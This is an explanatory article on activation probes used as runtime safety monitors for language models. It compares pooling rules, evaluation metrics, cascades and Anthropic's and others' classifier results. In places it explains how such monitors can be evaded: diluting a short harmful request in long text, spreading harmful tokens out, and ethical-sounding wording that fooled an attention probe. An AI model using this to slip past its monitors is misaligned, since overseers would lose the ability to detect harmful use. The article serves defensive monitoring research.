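# Probe designs for monitoring language models at runtime: linear, attention-pooled, nonlinear and sparse-autoencoder probes

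## How a probe turns activations into an alarm

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. It turns some of those numbers into a score for one property of the text, such as whether the user wants help breaking into a computer network. If the score is high enough, the surrounding system can block the answer, pause it, or send the conversation on for a closer check. Developers want these monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough on its own. People keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training.

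The obvious alternative is a second language model that reads each conversation and judges it. That can work well, but if the second model is about as capable as the first, it may double the cost of running the service, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Probes cost far less, and Google's work on them has led to their use in the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyber-related content. OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to two of its models in July, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The safeguards for its later Astra model build on that work, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

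### What the probe reads

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. Part of that computation, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest works on each token alone. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to predict the next token.

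The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, and a probe takes activations as input. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) monitored Llama-3.3-70B. That model has 80 layers, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 activations.

An activation describes a token in its context. The word "reaction" gets one vector in a question about baking and another in a question about nerve agents, because attention has already mixed in information from the earlier words. Each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so a probe can score an answer while the model is still writing it. The entries of the vector have no preassigned meanings. Probing works to the extent that the model, in learning to predict text, has come to represent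 the monitored property somewhere in these vectors. For many concepts the representation is roughly linear, so a weighted sum of the entries is enough to detect it.

The model already computes the activations to produce its answer and normally discards them afterwards, as Anthropic explains in its post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A linear probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion. A probe on a single layer needs about 8,000 operations per token, a million times fewer than the small classifier, which agrees with the reduction of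 six orders of magnitude that McKenzie and colleagues report.

Only those who run the model themselves or can otherwise access its activations can use a probe. Each probe is also specific to its model, because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI therefore trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

### The linear probe

The baseline in this field, as Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe it in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. Write x for an activation with d entries. The probe has d weights, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It computes a score

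z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and passes it through the sigmoid function to get a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of +5 gives 0.993, and a score of −1 gives 0.27. p may not match the actual probability that the text is harmful. McKenzie and colleagues found their own probes imperfectly calibrated and avoided treating 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score grows as an activation lies further along it. The points where z = 0 form a flat boundary between the two classes, which is why the probe is called linear.

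Training needs a set of examples with labels, y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless. The designer looks for the w and b that make the cross-entropy loss, added up over all examples, as small as possible:

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

For a harmful example, the loss is −log p. This is 0.01 when p = 0.99 and 4.6 when p = 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the total. The slope of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)x, so each training step moves w towards the activations of harmful examples that scored too low and away from those of harmless examples that scored too high. The language model stays frozen. With one fixed input vector per example, the loss has no local minima worse than the global one, so training produces much the same linear probe from any starting point. This is not guaranteed for probes with hidden layers.

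### Five choices between activations and verdict

The formula scores one activation. A monitor has to judge a whole text, and the training label usually belongs to the whole text too. Kramár and colleagues show that probes which look quite different on paper all fit one pipeline, and with the threshold included it comes down to five choices:

1. The layer. Kramár and colleagues take one from the middle of the model. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the remainder. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers into one very long vector.
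2. The transformation of each token's activation before scoring. A linear probe leaves the activation alone. An MLP probe sends it through a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, which allows curved boundaries. An SAE probe uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many thousands.
3. The scoring. A weighted sum turns each transformed activation into a number. Some designs use several sets of weights side by side, called heads, so that each token gets several scores.
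4. The pooling rule, which reduces thousands of token scores to one. It may take the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, or the highest average over any short stretch of text. In attention pooling it takes a weighted average, with learned weights that depend on the activations themselves.
5. The threshold above which the monitor raises a flag.

For a linear probe with mean pooling, the order of scoring and pooling makes no difference, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average activation. If the probe has a hidden layer or takes a maximum, the order matters, and averaging the activations first discards information that no later step can recover.

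### How to tell whether a monitor is any good

A monitor's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. The detection rate is one minus the FNR. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR, so a detection rate means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

For this reason, many comparisons hold the FPR fixed. The experimenter sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of harmless texts, then counts how many harmful texts score above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter limit. They let each classifier refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and compare how many attacks still get through.

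The other common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones too lax for live traffic. Suppose that 1% of harmless texts score above every harmful text and the other 99% score below every harmful text. The AUROC is then 0.99, but any threshold that flags less than 1% of harmless texts catches no harmful ones.

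Real probes also show a gap between AUROC and detection rate at a low FPR, though a less extreme one. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On their test data, at an FPR of 1%, it detected 43% of the target conversations, while the best language-model monitor in the comparison detected 55%.

A monitor's flags are also less reliable when violations are rare. Those test sets contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so at 43% detection and 1% FPR, about 98% of flags are correct. Violations are much rarer in live traffic. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. On 100,000 such turns, a monitor with the same two rates would catch about four of the nine violations and flag about 1,000 harmless turns, so only about one flag in 270 would be correct.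 The AUROC is the same in both settings because it compares harmful texts with harmless ones regardless of how many there are of each.

The AUROC also doesn't depend on the scores' absolute values. If every long text scored two points higher than a comparable short one, the ranking among long texts and the AUROC on them would stay the same, but a threshold chosen on short texts would produce many false alarms on long ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, warns that even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content, because a probe can rely on a shortcut in the data. McKenzie and colleagues had a similar problem with training examples they generated with GPT-4o. The first batch used particular words so heavily that they had to redesign the process and filter out examples that a simple word-counting classifier could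 label correctly.

### Passing the doubtful cases on

Few developers rely on a probe alone. In a cascade, the probe screens everything and passes some cases to a slower and more accurate classifier, usually a language model. A false positive from the probe then uses some extra computation instead of annoying a user, so the first threshold can be much looser. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe in Anthropic's system escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%, so roughly one escalation in a hundred ended in a refusal. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and runs the language model only when the score falls in between. In both designs, the second classifier can correct the probe's false positives, but harmful text that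 scores low enough on the probe never reaches it.

### Average or maximum

Pooling is the step most likely to make a probe that works on short texts fail on long ones. If a probe scores every harmless token −1, a harmless document of any length has a mean score of −1. Now suppose an attacker hides a 20-token harmful request in a longer document, and each of those tokens scores +5. The mean score is (20 × 5 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.88 if the document has 1,000 tokens, but −0.9988 if it has 100,000, which is almost the same as for a harmless document.

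In this toy example, a threshold of −0.9999 would still separate the two documents because all harmless tokens score the same. In practice their scores vary, and the variation can hide the small gap between the two means, which is 120/n for a text of n tokens. If harmless scores vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the mean score of a harmless text has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. At 1,000 tokens the gap is nearly four times that standard deviation, so the attack is easy to detect. At 100,000 tokens it is only about 0.4 times, and the attack is almost undetectable. Detection is harder still with real documents, because whole texts differ in subject and style, and those differences do not average out with length.

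The maximum has no such problem. It is +5 for the document with the attack whether the document has 1,000 tokens or a million. But the maximum also gives every harmless token its own chance to set off the alarm. Suppose that a harmless token crosses the threshold with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which grows quickly:

| Length of text (tokens) | Mean score with the attack | Mean score without it | Maximum with the attack | Harmless texts flagged by the maximum |
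|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.88 | −1 | +5 | about 1% |
| 100,000 | −0.9988 | −1 | +5 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.99988 | −1 | +5 | more than 99.9% |

The false-alarm rate per token would have to fall to about 1 in 100 million to bring false alarms back to 1% at a million tokens. This requires a higher threshold, and if the threshold is high enough, the probe will also miss the attack.

The last column assumes that tokens are independent. In practice, neighbouring tokens share a context, so high scores cluster. For the same false-alarm rate per token, fewer texts therefore trigger false alarms than the formula predicts. Those texts are likely to be on subjects close to the one the probe monitors, such as a security engineer's legitimate work, so the same people would trigger the alarm repeatedly.

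Designers of real monitors guard against both failures. Cunningham and colleagues smooth scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training because otherwise one token with an abnormally high score could get a whole exchange flagged. Kramár and colleagues wanted to catch a short attack in a very long prompt, so they designed a probe that keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head, which prevents harmless text from diluting the signal.

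A rule between the two extremes is to average the scores over a short window, slide the window along the text, and keep the highest average. With a window of 20 tokens, the hidden request above still scores +5 if its tokens are adjacent, while a single harmless token at +5 among neighbours at −1 scores only (5 − 19) / 20 = −0.7. The rule depends on the high-scoring tokens being close together. If the attacker spreads the same 20 tokens out so that no window holds more than one, the attack also scores −0.7.

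## High-stakes conversations: six ways of pooling compared

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules on the same activations, including the mean, the maximum and the sliding window. Their probes look for high-stakes conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. In their data, a request for help assessing the risk that a dam will fail is high-stakes, while a request for help designing a park is not. Both requests are legitimate, so a flag from this monitor means that a conversation deserves a closer look and doesn't imply that the user is doing anything wrong.

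### Synthetic training data, outside test data

McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the training data. It first produced pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, on the same subject and with the same kind of people. Then it wrote messages that someone in each situation might send to a language model, keeping the two messages in a pair as similar as it could. The instructions varied the tone, length, style and language (English, French, German or Hindi). GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages rated between 4 and 7 or rated with low confidence. That left about 8,000 messages, averaging roughly 100 tokens.

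The test data came from six existing collections:

| Test set | Contents | Test examples | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' transcribed reports | 604 | 785 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |
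| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 1,513 | 23 |

The probes faced a large distribution shift, since they were trained on short invented messages and tested on medical reports and tool calls up to eight times as long. GPT-4o labelled the test sets too, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, whether or not that idea was sound. To check the labels, the researchers annotated 20 examples from each set by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts need cultural background knowledge, they agreed with GPT-4o 75% of the time and with each other 58% of the time, so small differences between probes on that set are weak evidence that one is better.

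All the probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, where an activation has 8,192 entries. The researchers trained each design three times with different random seeds.

### The six rules

In the table, x_t is the activation of token t, n is the number of tokens, and z_t = w·x_t is the token's score, leaving out the constant. The last column shows the result of each rule on a toy text of four tokens with scores of −1, +5, −1 and −1.

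| Rule | Score of the whole text | Toy text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + z_n) / n | 0.5 |
| Maximum | the largest z_t | 5 |
| Last token | z_n | −1 |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest mean of T neighbouring scores | 2 (for T = 2) |
| Softmax | Σ α_t z_t, where α_t = exp(z_t/φ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/φ) | 2.15 (for φ = 5) |
| Attention | Σ α_t (v·x_t), where α_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ_s exp(q·x_s) | depends on q |

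McKenzie and colleagues used a window of T = 40 tokens for the rolling means. Most Aya prompts are shorter than that, so the window usually cannot slide.

The softmax rule takes a weighted average that gives higher-scoring tokens more weight. The temperature φ controls how much more. The rule approaches the mean at very high temperatures, where all tokens count almost equally, and the maximum at temperatures near zero. The experiment used φ = 5, which gives the +5 token in the toy text 53% of the weight.

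Attention pooling also takes a weighted average, but it uses one set of learned numbers to decide where to look and another to judge what is there:

1. The probe multiplies each activation by a query vector q. This gives every token a relevance number, q·x_t.
2. It raises e to the power of each relevance number and divides by the total. The results are the weights α_t, which are all positive and add up to 1.
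3. It multiplies each activation by a value vector v. This gives the token's evidence for high stakes, v·x_t.
4. It multiplies each token's evidence by its weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through the sigmoid function.

Training adjusts q and v together and needs only one label per text, so nobody has to mark which tokens matter. The probe has 16,384 weights, compared with 8,192 for the others, and needs about twice as much arithmetic as mean pooling.

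Suppose the four evidence values in the toy text are again −1, +5, −1 and −1. If the second token has a relevance of 3 and the others have 0, the second token gets 87% of the weight and the text scores 4.22. If the last token has the relevance of 3 instead, the text scores −0.74. Softmax pooling can't produce a score that low, because it always gives the most weight to the highest-scoring token, which keeps the text's score from falling below the mean of the values, here 0.5.

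McKenzie and colleagues show an example of this. In a prompt about a jammer, the word "jammer" had a high evidence value, but the query vector put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. That is sensible if the user really is a researcher, but it also suggests an easy way to fool the probe. In difficult prompts the team wrote by hand, ethical-sounding language in unethical requests, such as a call for "responsible money laundering", could make the probe fail.

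### Small gaps at the top

Attention, softmax and the mean did best. Attention had the highest mean AUROC on the development data, softmax was slightly ahead on the test data, and the mean was close behind both. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means generally scored lower than the top three, but nearly matched them on MTS Dialog, which contains conversations between doctors and patients.

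The researchers suggest that the stakes in those conversations depend on particular words, which a maximum would pick up. That may be right, but MTS Dialog is by far the smallest set, with 86 examples. At that size, an AUROC of about 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.025 from sampling alone, so a near-tie there is weak evidence.

The training method may also explain part of the attention probe's lead over the mean probe. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested attention probes on two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, at three layers each. It found that mean-pooled probes were more accurate when trained with L-BFGS, an optimiser that takes the curvature of the loss into account, than with AdamW, the usual choice for neural networks. McKenzie and colleagues used AdamW for every probe, so their mean probe may have been slightly less accurate than it could have been. The gaps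 between the probes are so small that a slight improvement would be enough to change their order.

EleutherAI's version of the attention probe has two additions. It has several heads, each with its own query and value vectors, and it adds up their results. A text can thus count as positive because of one kind of token that the first head looks for or another kind that the second head looks for. It also adds a position term to the relevance number, which for head h becomes

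q_h·x_t + m_h t

where m_h is a learned number. If m_h is zero, position has no influence. If it is large and positive, nearly all the weight goes to the end of the text, and the head turns into a last-token probe. The query vectors start at zero, so at the beginning of training the content of a token has no effect on its weight.

EleutherAI measured accuracy on two collections of text-classification tasks. The first covered subjects such as jailbreak prompts, banking questions and news topics. On these tasks, mean pooling generally beat using only the last token, and attention with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling. Attention with a single head, the design McKenzie and colleagues used, had mixed results against mean pooling. Adding a second head helped about as much as going from two to eight.

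On the second collection, from an earlier interpretability project called Neurons in a Haystack, the last token generally beat the mean. A single attention head improved on the mean, but even eight heads were not clearly better than the last token, and the results were noisy. This is a little odd, since an attention probe with a large enough position term is a last-token probe. Apparently a probe that can represent the best rule for a task doesn't always learn it from the available examples. EleutherAI concludes that attention is mostly comparable to whichever of the two simple rules suits the dataset. That would still be a good reason to use attention when you don't know in advance which rule that is.

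### Do the stakes depend on the whole conversation?

McKenzie and colleagues explain their ranking by arguing that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on every token, and that only attention, softmax and mean pooling take every token into account.

A last-token probe does have access to earlier context, because the language model's own attention has already mixed information from the whole conversation into the last token's activation. The explanation must be that the model doesn't carry information about the stakes to that position in a form that a linear probe can read. In the researchers' own illustrations of the attention probe, the result depends on a handful of words such as "money" and "launder", which fits poorly with the claim that every token counts.

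A better test is to change the task and see whether the ranking changes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They trained probes for high stakes, deception and sycophancy, pooling activations for each by last token, mean and attention. Some probes were logistic regressions, and others used the mass-mean direction, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

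For the high-stakes task, Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on a sample of McKenzie and colleagues' training data and tested them on the Anthropic conversations. Logistic regression with mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.774, attention had 0.755, and the mass-mean probe with mean pooling had 0.737. The two last-token probes scored lowest, with 0.687 and 0.686. Bajwa and Poesio had removed the chat template, the fixed markers around each turn, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. The last token was therefore an actual word, so the low scores of the last-token probes aren't just a result of reading an uninformative marker.

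The ranking was reversed on the sycophancy dataset, in which a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or corrects it. The replies follow a template and usually differ only in the final word. The last-token probes did best, with a top AUROC of 0.879 on questions from a new domain. The two mean-pooled probes did worst, because averaging mixes the one informative word with a dozen others that are the same in every reply. Attention pooling did nearly as well as the last-token probes, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the word that gave the answer.

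The results for deception fell in between. Logistic regression scored much higher with the mean than with the last token (0.722 versus 0.571), but a mass-mean probe on the last token scored 0.696.

This supports a more modest version of the original explanation, that the best pooling rule depends on where in the text the evidence is. However, Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer with a mean-pooled probe, which favors the mean, though the last token still did better on sycophancy. They also didn't check whether their sycophancy probes simply detect replies that echo the user.

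Bajwa and Poesio's scores are also much lower than McKenzie and colleagues' on the same conversations, where the attention probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of about 0.95. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap to model size, but size probably doesn't explain all of it. McKenzie and colleagues also tried an attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B, and its mean AUROC over the six test sets was 0.887, 0.03 below that of the probe on the larger model. Bajwa and Poesio used less training data and compressed their model to 8-bit numbers, and either could have contributed to the gap.

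Differences in conversation length may instead explain why the maximum performed poorly. The Anthropic conversations average 276 tokens with a standard deviation of 184, so some are several times as long as others. Since the maximum tends to rise with length, a long harmless conversation can score higher than a short high-stakes one. That would lower the maximum's AUROC even if the stakes always depended on a single word. The published ranking doesn't separate this effect from the one the researchers propose.

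Other comparisons from 2026 don't show that the maximum is generally weak either. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks probe scores for harmfulness through the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The maximum and the average both gave stable readings there, while the last token did not. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which uses texts about a sentence long, the last token was best for recognising environmental content and the maximum was best for social and governance content. However, this maximum is a different operation, because it takes the highest value of each activation entry separately. The resulting vector may not resemble any actual token's activation.

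A pooling rule can also look worse than it is when the probe was trained with a different rule. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction on last-token activations and then used it to score every token. In every case, taking the maximum of those scores did worse than using the last token's score. According to the paper, this shows only that a direction fitted at one position doesn't carry over to the others. McKenzie and colleagues avoided the problem by training each probe with the pooling rule it would later use.

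Averaging can dilute the signal from a harmful request, a problem that AUROC on whole test sets tends to obscure. One hand-written prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona, followed by precise instructions for harassing people on the streets. Putting the harmful request after the harmless one can lower the probe's score. This dilution occurred in a prompt of a few dozen tokens, even with the attention probe, which should in principle be able to concentrate on the harmful half. None of the test texts is longer than about 4,000 tokens, so the ranking also doesn't cover the very long prompts on which Kramár and colleagues found that attention fails.

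### When the plain average wins

An attention probe has to learn which tokens to emphasize as well as which features to detect, and that takes data. When McKenzie and colleagues reduced the training set, the mean probe did best at the smaller sizes, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it only with enough examples. The attention probe's extra parameters can't be the only reason, because the softmax probe has exactly as many parameters as the mean probe. A more likely reason is that the attention and softmax probes use their own scores to decide how much each token counts, so they can easily emphasize the wrong tokens while those scores are still poor.

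In October, Bakker and Louizos (2026) ran into a more persistent version of the problem in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They wanted probes that keep working when the developer switches to another language model. Their probes take as input a list of angles between the activation and those of several hundred reference examples, called anchors, rather than the raw activation. Because every model can process the same anchors, the list has the same meaning in each model. In one task, they trained the probe on 600 examples per dataset to predict whether a separate safety classifier would label a model's answer unsafe.

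On these anchored features, attention pooling did consistently worse than a linear probe with mean pooling, both on the model that supplied the training data and on others. Bakker and Louizos suspected that this was because few of the answers were unsafe, so training did little to align the query vector with the tokens that make an answer unsafe.

They tested this by giving the rare unsafe examples more weight in training. Attention-pooled probes improved substantially and mean-pooled probes did not generally benefit, which fits the explanation. But attention-pooled probes still did worse than mean-pooled ones overall, and stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, closed only a little more of the gap. On BeaverTails, one of the two datasets, attention-pooled probes nearly matched mean-pooled ones on short answers but did much worse on long ones.

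Scarce positives therefore explain only part of the result. The clearest evidence is that attention came close to the mean on the same task with ordinary activations. Something about combining attention with anchored features must also hurt performance, but Bakker and Louizos don't identify what. If a monitor reads raw activations and positives are rare, their finding is a reason to try the plain average first, though it is hardly grounds for ruling out attention.

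Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that mean pooling also did best on raw activations. They used four of the six rules to detect harmful answers written by Qwen2.5-32B. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless answers in a separate calibration set, but every probe flagged more than 1% of harmless answers in the test data. They also ran the probes while the model was writing and raised an alarm the first time the score crossed a threshold.

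| Rule | AUROC, complete answers | Detected / falsely flagged, complete answers | Detected / falsely flagged, during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 89.6% / 3.9% | 90.8% / 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 73.7% / 2.5% | 61.8% / 14.5% |
| Rolling means | 0.971 | 92.8% / 6.8% | 91.3% / 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 85.5% / 3.9% | 82.4% / 4.7% |

On complete answers, mean and attention pooling had the same false-positive rate, and the mean's detection rate was four points higher. The last token had a respectable AUROC but missed a quarter of the harmful answers at its threshold. While answers were still being written, the rolling means were clearly the best choice, since they caught as many harmful answers as the mean with about a fifth of the false alarms.

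Attention pooling does perform best in some comparisons. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) compares it with mean pooling, softmax pooling and a small neural network on mean-pooled activations, all on layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, and attention gave the strongest safety probe over three seeds. Because the best pooling rule varies between studies, a developer who has a few hundred labelled texts from their own task would do better to test two or three rules on them than to adopt the one that did best on another benchmark.

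### Few false alarms, and a few real examples

None of the top three rules made the probe good enough to work alone. At an FPR of 1%, Llama-3.3-70B with a suitable prompt had a detection rate of 55%, compared with 43% for McKenzie and colleagues' best probe. The probes' detection rate at that FPR was low on every test set except the doctors' reports in MT Samples. The probes had a higher AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but the prompted model detected more at an FPR of 1%.

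The probes did much better at an FPR of 20% to 40%, which a cascade can tolerate. The researchers built a cascade that ranked all the conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those conversations. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, checking 40% of the conversations gave the same AUROC as running that model on all of them. Even a one-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe on its own improved the result, so the two must make partly different mistakes. The cascade did not beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, but it came close with much less computation.

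A small amount of realistic training data improved the probes considerably. Four of the six collections had development examples available for training. The researchers took a probe trained on the synthetic messages and trained it for 20 more passes on a few examples from the collection in question, half of them high-stakes. In a post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 such examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any language-model monitor in the study. Probes trained on both the synthetic messages and the real examples beat probes trained on the real examples alone.

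Those 32 examples made more difference than the choice among the three leading pooling rules. But the comparison with the language-model monitors is less fair than it looks, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the monitors on the same examples. A monitor with billions of adjustable weights might have gained as much from them, or more.

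## Anthropic's weapons classifiers: from averaged prompts to streamed answers

Anthropic turned to probes to reduce the compute used by an existing safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate language models to recognise attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other Claude models wrote the training examples by following a "constitution", a written set of rules about what users may and may not ask for. Anthropic reported that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

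*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this work could reuse the main model's computation. The study covered only prompts and only biological weapons. A prompt classifier reads the same text as the main model, so the two can share computation, and prompts make up most of the tokens that a service processes.

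The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half harmless. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were disguised dangerous questions, using some disguises that were not in the training data. Another 2,500 were prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers from a Claude 3.5 model. The harmless test prompts included many from OR-Bench, which has many harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the classifiers raised more false alarms in this test than they would on ordinary traffic.

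### Mean, moving average and suffix

The study compared three linear probes. The mean probe applies ordinary mean pooling. The exponential-moving-average (EMA) probe is trained in the same way but used differently. It scores every token separately and keeps a running average that quickly forgets the past:

s_t = σ(w·x_t)

EMA_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 EMA_{t−1}, starting from EMA₀ = 0

The prompt's score is the highest value the running average reaches. If one token scores 1 and all the others score 0, the average rises to 0.5, then falls to 0.25 and 0.125. Three consecutive tokens that score 1 raise it to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and k such tokens raise it to 1 − 0.5^k. A plain average of the same scores over a 1,000-token prompt would be 0.001 for the single token and 0.003 for the three.

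The sigmoid keeps every s_t below 1, so a single token can't raise the average above 0.5 if the others score zero, however extreme its activation. Crossing a threshold of 0.8 takes about three high-scoring tokens close together.

The evidence in an exponential average with weight α has the same average age as in a plain average over the last 2/α − 1 tokens. A weight of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a window of three tokens, which is still very little text. The probe also takes a maximum over the whole prompt, and Kramár and colleagues found its false alarms to be a serious problem on very long prompts.

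The suffix probe appends a question to the prompt, asking whether the dialogue contains information that enables biological harm, and reads only the last token's activation. To answer the question, the model has to gather the relevant information by that token. This addresses a likely weakness of the last-token probes in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, where nothing in particular required the model to gather information about the stakes at the end of the text.

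The drawback is that the main model must process the additional tokens. Cunningham and colleagues put the overhead at about 3% of the main model's compute, compared with 0.1% for the mean and EMA probes. The 0.1% is only illustrative, because the true figure depends on confidential details of Anthropic's model.

The probes were compared with two alternatives. The first was a set of dedicated classifiers, language models of five sizes trained on the same prompts. The largest was as big as the main model, and the smallest used 0.6% as much compute. The second reused the main model up to its final layer and trained a separate copy of that layer to complete the suffix with "harmful" or "not". Training a copy leaves the original layer, and so the main model's answers, unchanged.

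### An AUROC for rare false alarms

Most of the ordinary AUROC comes from FPRs above 10%, which are too high for live traffic. The detection rate at a single low FPR is more relevant, but it is noisy because it depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores.

Cunningham and colleagues used a compromise they call log-space AUROC, which is the area under the curve of detection rate against FPR, with the FPR on a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 10%. If the area is scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1, it equals the average detection rate over FPRs spaced evenly on that axis. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, although it is only a tenth as wide on a linear axis.

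The extreme monitor from the discussion of AUROC detects nothing at FPRs below 1% and everything at higher FPRs. Its ordinary AUROC is 0.99, but its log-space AUROC is only 0.5. Random guessing detects 0.1% of harmful texts at an FPR of 0.1% and 10% at an FPR of 10%, which gives it a log-space AUROC of about 0.02. The two kinds of AUROC are therefore not comparable, and a monitor with a log-space AUROC of 0.6 may be fairly good.

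### Same training, very different results

The table lists the classifiers from best to worst by log-space AUROC. Where two are close, the order is approximate.

| Classifier | Approximate cost (share of main model) |
|---|---|
| Dedicated, full size | 100% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) |
| Dedicated, second largest | 25% |
| Dedicated, middle size | 9% |
| EMA probe and suffix probe, about equal | 0.1% (illustrative) and 3% |
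| Dedicated, second smallest | 2% |
| Dedicated, smallest | 0.6% |
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) |

The mean probe did worse than the smallest dedicated model. The EMA probe, trained in the same way, ranked between the second- and third-smallest. The two probes differ only in how they handle activations at test time, which makes this an unusually clean comparison of pooling methods. The ranking was different for high-stakes conversations, where the mean came close to the top and the maximum did poorly. The difference in data probably explains this. A dangerous question can occupy a small part of a long prompt, while the high-stakes test sets contained mostly short texts, and the overall subject of many conversations made the stakes clear.

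The retrained layer slightly outperformed a dedicated classifier that needs about six times as much compute. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain. However, the retrained layer's loss on held-out synthetic prompts was no better than that of much smaller dedicated models that did far worse on the real test. A developer who relied on the synthetic data to choose a design would have rejected one of the best. Cunningham and colleagues think that starting from the larger model helps a classifier handle unfamiliar inputs, and that this benefit shows only when the test data differ from the training data.

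They also tried each cheap classifier as the first stage of a cascade, with the full-size one as the second. If the first stage passes on a fraction f of harmless prompts, the total cost is

cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

With an EMA probe at 0.1% and f = 4%, this comes to 4.1% of the main model's compute. A single retrained layer uses 4.25% before the second stage runs. This is why the EMA probe was the best first stage for compute budgets below about 5%, even though the retrained layer is the better classifier. With either first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the full-size classifier's compute without a significant loss in performance. At some thresholds it did slightly better, probably because the two stages make different mistakes and the first removes some false alarms that the second would have raised.

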